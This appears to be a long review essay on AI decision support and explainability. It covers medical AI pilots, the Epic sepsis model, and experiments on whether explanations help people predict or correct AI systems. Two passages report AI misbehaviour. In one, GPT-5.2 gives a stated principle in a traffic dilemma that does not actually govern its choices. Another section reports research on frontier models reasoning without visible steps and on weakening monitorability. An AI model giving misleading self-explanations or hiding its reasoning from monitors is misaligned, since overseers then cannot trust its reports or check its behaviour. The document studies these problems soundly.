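The law may discourage doctors from overruling AI, even when they have good reason to. Doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit, according to research reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). If so, a doctor has a reason to accept a recommendation she doubts, and she may rarely use the veto that her hospital counts on as a safeguard.

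### Loosening review in Utah

Utah is letting a company earn an exemption from case-by-case review. A state programme can temporarily waive rules for companies that submit a safety plan and accept monitoring (Utah Department of Commerce, *Medical Board Doctronic Response*, 2026). Under this programme, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot on 5 October 2026 in which its app prescribes acne treatments. The app uses photographs of the patient's face and a medical questionnaire to choose from eight creams and gels. The pilot covers only adults with mild or moderate acne and excludes pregnant patients, among others (Cybernews, *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*).

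HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages of review. A physician checks the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued. For the next 400, the app issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month, though KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes the last stage as a weekly sample. The app is decision support only for the first 100 patients, since after that nobody reviews its prescriptions before they reach the pharmacy.

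The company's chief medical adviser says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had already tested the system on more than 10,000 cases. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the system agreed with doctors more than 96% of the time in the company's internal tests. Agreement is a limited measure because a case counts as a success if the system and the doctor make the same mistake, and as a failure if the system is right and the doctor is wrong.

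The early stages can rule out common errors but not rare ones. If the first 100 patients pass without a serious mistake, the true rate could still be about 3%, since a system with that rate has roughly a 5% chance of making no serious mistakes in 100 cases (0.97¹⁰⁰). After 500 cases without one, the rate could still be about 0.6%. The later spot-checks are also unlikely to catch rare mistakes. If the app treated 2,000 patients in a month and prescribed dangerously for two of them, a random 10% sample would have only a 19% chance of including either one. The company must also report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, which should catch bad reactions faster than the sample does but won't catch a misdiagnosis that causes no visible harm for months.

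For acne creams this may be enough, because the usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Utah's earlier pilot carries more risk because it lets software from another company, Doctronic, renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including treatments for diabetes and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending that pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). The state continued it but removed two drugs. Nolla met the board before the acne pilot, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews.

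### The Epic sepsis model

A record is useful only if somebody independent has measured it. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model from Epic, the health-records company, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, using 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. With the alert threshold at a score of 6, the results were:

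| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, and only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time. It was right for 80% of stays, whereas a model that never raised an alert would have been right for 93%.

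Epic had reported that its model would score a patient with sepsis higher than one without it between 76% and 83% of the time. Wong and colleagues found that at Michigan it did so 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Epic objected that the study left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) later found that the result depended heavily on when they measured it. The figure was 87% when they used predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 62% when they used only those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell close to chance when they used only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model's predictions apparently reflected doctors' own suspicions, through the tests and treatments they had ordered. It was therefore least useful before doctors suspected sepsis, when a warning would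 have helped most.

When COVID-19 reached 24 US hospitals in 2020, the share of patients who set off the sepsis alert rose from 9% to 21%, and Michigan switched the alerts off that April. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, because severe COVID-19 can cause sepsis, but no one could tell how many from the model's 2019 record.

In 2022 Epic changed how it defined the onset of sepsis, made its model less dependent on antibiotic orders, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients first. Supporters of the reliability view can fairly cite this history, because researchers discovered the failure by counting missed patients, and no explanation of a single alert would have revealed it. But hospitals had been using the model for years before anyone published the count, and Epic needed to know what the model relied on to improve it.

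### One person's place in the average

Huang and Grote point out that a test predicts future performance only if it includes enough cases and they resemble those the system will be used on. Even then, the result is an average. The lender's 95%, for example, combines 60% accuracy for self-employed applicants, who account for most of the errors, with 99% for everyone else, so it shouldn't reassure a self-employed applicant. She might ask how accurate the system is for self-employed people in seasonal work with under two years of accounts, but the lender may have seen only three such applicants, which is too few to measure accuracy.

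A system can also have an excellent record at predicting the wrong quantity. Huang and Grote cite the use of health costs as a stand-in for health needs. A patient who needs care but has never been able to get it has low health costs, so a model could predict her costs accurately and still give her low priority.

Supporters of relying on tested performance still have to accept some need for contestability, because a good record can't identify the people the system treats wrongly. For the applicant with the namesake, a bank statement is better evidence than any accuracy figure. The lender needs her complaint too, because its record contains almost no information about wrong refusals unless some refused applicants come back and prove the decision was wrong.

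## Do explanations help people predict what a system will do?

Explanations have clearly helped people predict what a system will do only in a few of the conditions researchers have tested. In one experiment, explanations made people much more confident but barely more accurate. Language models that take the place of people in such tests usually improve with explanations, sometimes by a lot.

### Film reviews, incomes and fake hotels

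Hase and Bansal ran the first experiments to isolate the effect of explanations on people's predictions. They collected 2,166 predictions of two neural networks' outputs from 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

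Each student worked with one of five kinds of explanation: LIME, anchors, prototypes, "decision boundary" explanations, or a combination of all four. Prototypes show the most similar case the model has stored, and decision boundary explanations edit the input one step at a time until the output changes. The students took forward tests, with 16 cases to learn from, and counterfactual tests on edited versions of cases. In both, they made predictions before and after seeing explanations.

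Without explanations, the students correctly predicted 63% of the outputs for film reviews and 71% for census records. LIME raised their accuracy by 11 points on the census records, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 20 points, but by only one point on the film reviews. Prototypes raised accuracy by 9.5 points in counterfactual tests, but not in forward tests. The other effects were too small to distinguish from chance. Students who got all four kinds of explanation together did not clearly improve.

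The two clear gains are also less certain than they look. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, grouping the same answers once by type of data and once by type of test. At the usual 5% threshold, about one in 20 would look significant even if no explanation had any effect. But the confidence intervals were wide, so the experiments could easily have missed a real improvement of five points.

One film review suggests why explanations often failed. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". The edited version replaced that word with "teary", among other changes, and the rating became negative. The anchor couldn't help anyone predict this, because it applies only to sentences containing "bittersweet". After seeing their explanations, only 7 of 13 students predicted the change, and no kind of explanation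 had improved their accuracy.

LIME worked better for "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the network rated as positive. LIME gave the most positive weight to "funny" and "moment". The edited version kept both words, so a student could infer that the rating would stay positive. Of the six students who saw LIME or prototype explanations for this review, three predicted correctly before seeing them and five did afterwards.

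The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the system had produced its output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. A bank that asks its officers which explanations they like may therefore learn little about which ones help them predict what the system will do.

In the forward tests, some students had trouble remembering what they had learned earlier. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) reduced this problem by giving people one test case after every two training cases. Participants predicted whether a model would classify a hotel review as genuine or fake. They could also edit the review and watch the output change, a form of what-if access. Some participants also saw the words that mattered most to the model highlighted, but only during training. The models were right almost 90% of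 the time, compared with about 60% for people, so participants couldn't predict the models' answers well just by judging the reviews themselves.

One of the models was linear and added up a weight for each word. Participants who had seen these weights during training correctly predicted 54.5% of its outputs, and those who hadn't predicted 53.1%. The difference is well within the margin of error, and both figures are close to the 50% that guessing would give. No explanation definitely improved people's predictions of BERT, a neural network for language. As with the apartment prices, people struggled to predict a linear model with more than a few weights.

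The weights did help participants with a different task, editing a review to make the model less confident in its classification. In the test phase, people who had seen the linear model's weights lowered its confidence by an average of 8.9 points, compared with 5.9 for the others. For BERT, standard explanations made no such difference, but seeing which words mattered most to a linear model that imitated BERT did help. Participants had apparently learned that certain words pushed the output one way or the other, but not how the model would classify a whole review. Similarly, a loan officer might know that missed payments lower a score and still mispredict who gets a loan.

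All the participants had what-if access, so Arora and colleagues couldn't measure how much it helped. Even with it, participants weren't good at predicting either model's output after 20 training reviews.

### People reading a language model's reasons

A language model can explain itself in ordinary sentences, which should be easier to use than a list of weights. Hong and Roth tested such explanations in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026). OpenAI's GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions that depended on general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. It either reasoned step by step before answering or justified its answer afterwards.

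Twenty-eight volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, and then predicted its answer to an altered question. They made each prediction without an explanation and then with one. Hong and Roth altered the questions in seven ways and collected 100 predictions for each:

| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
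| Replaced a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Changed a quantifier, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Rewritten by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain was about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which is small enough that it could be due to chance. The paper's abstract calls the improvement consistent for both people and models, but the change for people ranged from a two-point drop to a six-point gain.

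The volunteers' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, yet they still mispredicted more than a third of the answers. This is bad for oversight, because an officer who feels sure that he knows how a system behaves has less reason to check it.

Judging by the volunteers' written comments, explanations were most useful when they contained a rule that also applied to the altered question. One volunteer read that some school programmes offer free or cheap lunches to eligible students, and used this to predict GPT-4's answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Explanations were less useful when the new question changed a condition that the explanation didn't cover. One volunteer couldn't tell whether GPT-4 would still answer that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737 under different conditions.

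Some explanations made people's predictions worse. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use the comparison as an example of a persuasive detail that has no bearing on the model's next answer.

### What model judges gain

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a second language model, called a model judge, to predict the first model's answers instead. Hong and Roth tested two model judges. On average, explanations improved the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger judge's by about 15, compared with two points for people. On the questions that people had also answered, a model judge made the same prediction as a person only about 60% of the time, when chance agreement would be 50%.

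The rules may account for part of this gap. The volunteers had to guess every time, but a model judge could abstain if it didn't have enough information. An explanation might therefore have raised a judge's score partly by making it guess more often.

In a follow-up in June 2026, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the same two researchers used only model judges. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and the judge predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. These were the gains in the share of answers that the judge predicted exactly:

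| What the judge read | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18 to 24 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 10 to 17 |
| The model's justification, written afterwards | 3 to 4 |
| The influential evidence, rewritten fluently by another model | about 2 |
| The single most influential word | about 0 |

The difference between the two kinds of self-explanation is striking because, in the January experiments, justifications helped model judges at least as much as step-by-step reasoning did. Which kind works better evidently depends on the test. The poor result for fluent rewriting also suggests that making an explanation more pleasant to read does not necessarily make it more informative.

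Step-by-step reasoning may have helped so much because it told the judge what was in the passage. To check this, Hong and Roth gave the judge one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning raised the judge's accuracy by 24 points when the judge was predicting Llama's own answers, and by an average of 18 points when it was predicting the other two models' answers. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from information useful for predicting any of the models.

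### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of cases

Mayne and colleagues ran a much larger test in February 2026, with cases closer to real decision support. They took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. Six contained records about people, and the models had to predict outcomes such as heart disease, the return of breast cancer, or whether an employee would soon leave. The seventh contained dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups of people. A language model answered the first case in each pair and explained its answer. Five model judges then predicted its answer to the second case, with and without the explanation.

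Explanations helped the judges predict the behavior of all 18 language models tested. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalized gain, the share of the possible improvement that explanations achieved, ranged from 11% to 37%.

The average normalized gain was 43% on the diabetes prediction dataset but only 6% on the traffic dilemmas. Bigger models in the Qwen 3 family gave more useful explanations, but the proprietary models showed no clear relation between size and usefulness. A lender therefore can't assume that a more capable model will give better explanations, or that explanations useful for one kind of decision will be useful for another.

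Some of the judges' errors were unavoidable because a language model may give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated how well a judge would do if it always knew the model's most likely answer. For one Qwen model, this upper limit was a normalized gain of 78%, but the explanations produced a gain of only 36%. Most of the shortfall therefore has causes other than randomness.

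### Explanations that mislead

An explanation can also lead its reader to the wrong prediction. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five judges to predict the wrong answer. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model. The smallest models had the highest rates, and frontier models had a rate of about 7%.

In one of the traffic dilemmas, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, and its stated reason was that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed this would expect it to make the same choice with the men and women swapped. When the researchers swapped them, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5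 behaved similarly on the same question.

The stated principle sounds reasonable, and a reader who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt it. The pair of answers shows that this principle didn't govern both choices, but one pair isn't enough to establish a general preference for saving women, since language models are somewhat random. An overseer who can change a system's inputs and see the new output could run the same check on a recommendation.

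When models predicted people's incomes, highly misleading explanations were more common if the two people being compared differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the facts most relevant to the task. Such explanations therefore don't seem to be mainly about hiding prejudice. This is only partly reassuring for a lender, because borrowers also need to know how their income and missed payments affect the decision.

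If the 7% rate carried over to lending, a bank that explained 1,000 decisions would give about 70 explanations that misled every reader about a similar case. Loan officers would have no obvious way to tell which ones.

### Whether models know their own reasons

Any sensible account of why a patient might have heart disease could help a judge predict the model's other diagnoses, even if it didn't describe how the model reached this one. Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's self-explanations contain anything more by replacing each one with an explanation from a model of a different family that had given the same answer.

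The models' own explanations were more useful in all five families:

| Model family | Normalized gain, own explanations | Normalized gain, another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

This advantage held even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The Gemma 3 models had an advantage even though they don't reason privately before they answer. In models that do, part of the advantage might come from being able to use that reasoning when they explain their answers.

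The advantage was small, though. Another model's explanations gave the judges about 88% of the benefit of self-explanations for the GPT-5 family and 95% for Gemma 3.

The remaining advantage doesn't have to come from introspection either. Suppose a model gives cholesterol unusual weight when it assesses heart disease. Its explanation may mention cholesterol because the model detected what drove its answer, or only because it rates cholesterol as a good reason for such a diagnosis. Either way, the explanation would help a judge predict the model's other diagnoses. The difference matters when a model's choices don't match the reasons it rates as good, as in the traffic dilemma. An explanation based only on those reasons would then mislead the reader.

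### When a model stands in for a person

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced an automated test of whether explanations help a model judge predict a classifier's outputs. In each experimental setting, the judge read a description of the classification task, usually studied examples of the classifier's outputs, with or without explanations, and then predicted the outputs for new cases. Model judges are attractive because they are cheap: running 24,560 settings with one judge cost about $7. Poché and colleagues present the test as an approximation that can help researchers decide which studies with people are worth paying for.

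In September 2026, Poché and a mostly different group re-examined this kind of test in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They found that a judge can often predict a classifier's output by doing the classification itself.

Like Hase and Bansal, the researchers used equal numbers of cases that the classifier got right and wrong, so a judge that always gave the correct classification would predict only 50% of the outputs. But on several datasets, judges scored above 70% when they had seen only the task description and the category names, with no examples of the classifier's behaviour. The cases that the classifier got right can contribute at most 50 points to that score, so the judges must have predicted at least 20 of every 50 mistakes, or 40%, perhaps because the same texts were hard for both to classify.

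This left little for explanations to add. In one task, a classifier used short biographies to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One method explained the category "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", and another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against it. To a person, the words about teeth are obviously more informative, but the judge's average score was 71.2% with either. Explicitly telling judges to imitate the classifier generally made their predictions worse. Explanations made the clearest difference when the categories were hard to separate, such as anger and annoyance, because the judges then couldn't do the task as easily themselves.

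One remedy is to replace the category names with labels such as "Class 0". A judge then can't use background knowledge about surgeons unless it works out which label means "surgeon". But explanations can reveal this. To demonstrate the problem, Poché and colleagues invented an "explanation" that consisted only of the category's real name. It contained no information about how the classifier worked, yet judges that received it scored higher than those that received any of the real explanations.

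They recommend that researchers include this sort of empty explanation as a comparison, test more of the classifier's errors, use several model judges, and choose tasks that language models can't already do. The judges they used were fairly small and didn't reason before answering, so the problems might be less serious with stronger judges.

Mayne and colleagues compare the same judges with and without explanations, so the first problem affects their results less. If a judge can already predict an answer by diagnosing the patient itself, that answer doesn't add to the measured gain. But an explanation may also help the judge diagnose the patient, and the comparison can't distinguish this from the benefit of learning about the model. The small difference between self-explanations and those written by other models suggests that much of the gain could come from help with the diagnosis.

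People can also take the shortcut of doing the task themselves. The bigger problem is that people and model judges can respond very differently to the same explanation, as they did in Hong and Roth's experiments. If an explanation improves a model judge's predictions, that is evidence that the text contains useful information, but a person might still overlook it, forget it, or focus on a persuasive detail instead.

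### Reasoning that models don't write down

The step-by-step reasoning that was so useful to model judges may be becoming less informative. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The institute's researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

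If a model has to write out the steps to solve a problem, those steps are likely to contain something that affects its answer, but they may have less to do with how it reached the answer if it could have solved the problem without them. A lender that relies on a language model's written reasoning would therefore need to repeat its tests when it switches to a newer model. But the institute's work mainly concerns agents that carry out long tasks, and it doesn't show that explanations of individual recommendations have become less useful for prediction.

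### People and model judges on one scale

The experiments started from different levels of accuracy, which makes their results hard to compare directly. Normalized gains put them on one scale:

| Experiment | Who predicted | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal, LIME on census records | People | 70.7% | 82.0% | 0.38 |
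| Hase and Bansal, prototypes in counterfactual tests | People | 63.1% | 72.7% | 0.26 |
| Hase and Bansal, LIME on film reviews | People | 62.7% | 63.7% | 0.03 |
| Arora and colleagues, weights of a linear model | People | 53.1% | 54.5% | 0.03 |
| Hong and Roth, GPT-4's self-explanations | People | 61.4% | 63.4% | 0.05 |
| Mayne and colleagues, self-explanations of 18 models | Model judges | varies | varies | 0.11 to 0.37 |

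The best result for people is as large as any of the averages for model judges, so explanations can greatly improve people's predictions. But that result comes from one method, used on records with a few clearly labelled facts, and the same method barely helped with film reviews. This is mildly encouraging for a lender with a short application form, and much less so for a hospital whose system reads doctors' notes. For language models that explain themselves, the only evidence from people is one small experiment, and the gain it found might be due to chance.

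Self-explanations helped model judges predict the behavior of all 18 models that Mayne and colleagues tested, which is strong evidence that they improve prediction for such judges. The evidence is weaker on how much of that improvement comes from information about the particular model, and a substantial minority of the explanations misled every judge.

A bank cannot learn from either kind of experiment how well its own officers would predict its system. The participants were students, paid online workers and volunteers, who spent at most a few hours learning about an unfamiliar model. Officers who have used the same system for years might get more from an explanation because they know what to look for, or less because they can already predict the easy cases.

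A bank could find out whether explanations help its officers predict its system by running Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test with those officers and old files. Measuring an accuracy of about 60% to within two percentage points would take roughly 2,300 predictions, or 92 from each of 25 officers. The bank should also ask officers how confident they are in their predictions, since an explanation that makes them more confident but no more accurate could be worse for the bank than no explanation.

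## Does understanding a system help people catch its mistakes?

In most experiments, explanations have done little to help people catch a system's mistakes, and in one large series they did harm. Explanations have worked best when people could use them to check the answer itself, which is easier for a maze than for a loan decision or a diagnosis.

### One bedroom, three bathrooms

In four experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people to guess a model's output and to estimate apartment prices with the model's help. The researchers could then compare how well people predicted the model with how well they corrected it.

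Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, however many of them the model used. The two-input model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The model goes wrong on unusual apartments because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, even if there are more bathrooms than bedrooms. To exploit this, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model values it at 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000, well above a sensible estimate. People saw this figure rounded to $1.5 million.

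In the first experiment, people who could see the model's weights gave answers about $37,000 closer to this inflated figure than people who couldn't. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers typically varied). In the second experiment, the prices were divided by ten in case New York prices had confused people, and the difference was about 0.3 standard deviations.

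The benefit for prediction was much larger. In both experiments, people who saw the two-input model with its weights predicted its output more accurately than the other groups did, by 0.9 to 1.0 standard deviations. But in a later experiment that used only two-input models, visible weights also made people worse at correcting the model's errors.

Visible weights didn't help much with ordinary apartments either. People who could see the weights of the simplest model followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-input model with hidden weights, though on average they would have done better by accepting the predictions unchanged.

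The researchers could see from the visible weights that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they designed the odd apartments to expose this weakness. Transparency therefore helped experts looking for failures in advance, even though it hindered lay people pricing one apartment after another.

### Anchoring and overload

The third and fourth experiments tested ways to reduce the harm. The table shows how much worse people were at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment when they could see the weights, in standard deviations:

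| Experiment | What happened before people gave their final price | Harm from visible weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They guessed the model's output, then saw it | 0.19 |
| 2 | The same, with prices divided by ten | 0.34 |
| 3 | They estimated the price themselves before hearing of any model | 0.01 |
| 4, no warning | They saw the model's output | 0.37 |
| 4, with warning | They saw the model's output and a message about the odd layout | 0.00 |

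One possible mechanism is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen or stated. In the first two experiments, people estimated the price while looking at their own guess of the model's output. Those who understood the model had correctly guessed a high figure. Those who didn't had guessed a lower one, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout. Their guess was wrong about the model, but it was a better starting point for estimating the price.

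In the third experiment, people estimated all twelve prices before they learned there would be a model. They then saw its predictions beside their own estimates, which they could revise. The harm from visible weights disappeared, perhaps because people had already noticed the bathrooms, or because they now anchored on their own estimates. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign people to estimate first, so the evidence comes from comparing separate experiments, which also differed in how much training people had.

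The fourth experiment removed the step of guessing the model's output, and the harm recurred, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that information overload also played a part, with the model's numbers distracting people from the apartment.

To test this, they showed half the participants a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved people's corrections by about a third of a standard deviation, and seeing the model's weights no longer made them worse. For another unusual apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the harm from seeing the weights fell from 0.35 to 0.16 standard deviations, a drop that could be due to chance. Overload is a plausible explanation, but the message would also help people who had noticed the number of bathrooms without realising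 that it mattered.

### Clinicians and a biased system

People who know the subject might do better than lay people guessing at New York prices. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, the clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including X-rays and test results, and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw advice from an ordinary system for some patients and a deliberately biased one for others. Half the clinicians also saw explanations.

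Without any advice, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows the change in percentage points:

| Advice | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased system | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Biased advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy to about 62%, well below their level without the system. Explanations recovered only about a fifth of the loss, and that improvement was not statistically significant.

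The explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray that the system had used. For the biased system, these parts had nothing to do with the disease. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour had expected clinicians to notice that the highlighted parts were irrelevant and disregard the system.

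They presumably knew that weak bones aren't a sign of pneumonia, so a lack of medical knowledge is unlikely to explain the result. They may not have known how to read the highlighting, or may not have studied it closely in an online survey with no real patients. They also had to work out from the picture that something was wrong, while the message in the apartment experiment stated the problem in words.

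Explanations also add little when the advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The last gain wasn't statistically significant. Every surgeon went through the three stages in the same order, so some of that gain may also come from looking at the scans again.

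Some evidence suggests that explanations can help people catch mistakes. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* tested how lay people understood radiology reports. In some cases where the reader and the AI were both wrong, readers switched to the right answer after seeing the explanation for the AI's wrong answer. The researchers think that explanations can lead people to reflect on their own judgement. If so, an explanation may sometimes help even if it doesn't persuade anyone to trust the system.

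### More accurate decisions, more overreliance

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. People given an AI's advice and an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but most of that gain seems to come from the advice. Compared with advice alone, explanations raised accuracy by only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). That would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

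Even this estimate may be too high. The gain from explanations was 0.28 standard deviations in studies at high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk, where it could easily be due to chance. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

Haag measured accuracy, which can rise while people get worse at catching mistakes. Suppose a lender's system is right about 90 of 100 applicants, and its loan officer treats its recommendations as follows:

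| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations he follows, out of 90 | 80 | 88 |
| Wrong recommendations he follows, out of 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 84 | 89 |

Explanations have led to five more correct decisions at the bank, but they have also raised overreliance from 60% to 90%, so the officer now catches only one in ten of the system's mistakes. His decisions have improved because he agrees more often with a system that is usually right. The bank could have got 90 correct decisions by using the system without him.

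A November 2026 experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a similar but less extreme pattern with a system that combined several kinds of data. Participants who saw only the system's overall advice responded appropriately in 61.8% of cases, meaning that they followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice. The figure was 63.9% for those who also saw explanations, and 66.9% for those who saw explanations and separate advice based on each kind of data. But people who got more information were just more inclined to follow the advice, and were no better at telling good advice from bad.

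Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7%. If the four groups in the experiment were about the same size, these figures imply that the system was right about 75% of the time, and that people overrode about 39% of its wrong advice and 28% of its correct advice. They had some ability to spot mistakes, but would have scored better by accepting all of its advice.

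Explanations might increase agreement because people take them as a sign of competence. An officer may assume that a system able to give reasons probably has good ones. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites several studies in which the mere presence of an explanation raised trust, in one case regardless of its quality. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) cites research in which people felt they understood a system after reading explanations with no useful information in them. This fits the experiment in which GPT-4's explanations made people much more confident but barely better at predicting it. But explanations don't always have this effect, since they did not increase the clinicians' losses from biased advice.

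### Answers that are cheap to check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. In their view, it does this only if checking the answer with the explanation takes less effort than working it out alone.

Their main example is a maze. If an AI says only that there is a way through, a person has to solve the maze to check. If the AI also draws its path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Many hard problems in computer science also take an enormous amount of work to solve, perhaps, but have solutions that are quick to check. A path that crosses a wall shows that the AI's explanation is wrong, but its answer may still be right because there may be another way out.

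Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tests of explanations to see when a person and an AI together did better than either alone. This happened in all five tests where they judged that the explanation made the answer checkable, and in three of the other 24. In those three, people did just as well with the AI's answer and confidence score as with an explanation. However, Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations made answers checkable, which makes it easier to find a pattern. The five successful tests also used mazes, trivia and reading questions, where a correct answer already exists.

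*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea more directly by varying how hard it was to check an answer. Across five studies, 731 people chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. When it was wrong, its explanation always showed a path that went through a wall.

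Drawing the path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, which people could solve fairly easily themselves, but it reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50 grids). Written directions such as "left, up, right, up" described the same path but didn't reduce overreliance, presumably because following them took so much effort. People also didn't rely on the AI more when it gave written directions than when it gave only its answer, which is further evidence that people don't always treat an explanation as a sign of competence.

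In another version, the line turned blue wherever the path continued beyond a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this followed wrong advice. But a program that can colour the line blue has already detected the mistake, so it could withhold the answer instead. The result still shows that people will reject advice they know to be wrong.

People also relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right. This explanation is more hopeful than a fixed human bias, because designers and employers can change the effort and the reward.

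Explanations of most high-stakes recommendations fail Fok and Weld's test. A list of weights tells a judge which facts raised a defendant's risk score, but not whether he will be arrested again. A system may also reach a wrong answer for a plausible reason, or the right answer for a bad one. When the answer is right but the reason is bad, a judge who rejects the answer because of the reason makes a mistake, and a judge who just ignores the reason still has to decide the case independently.

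On this account, even faithfulness matters little for a single decision. An explanation that misdescribes how the system found an answer is still useful if it lets someone confirm the answer, as a proof can be useful even if the mathematician first guessed the result. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn how a system behaves over time, and that they help find faults during development.

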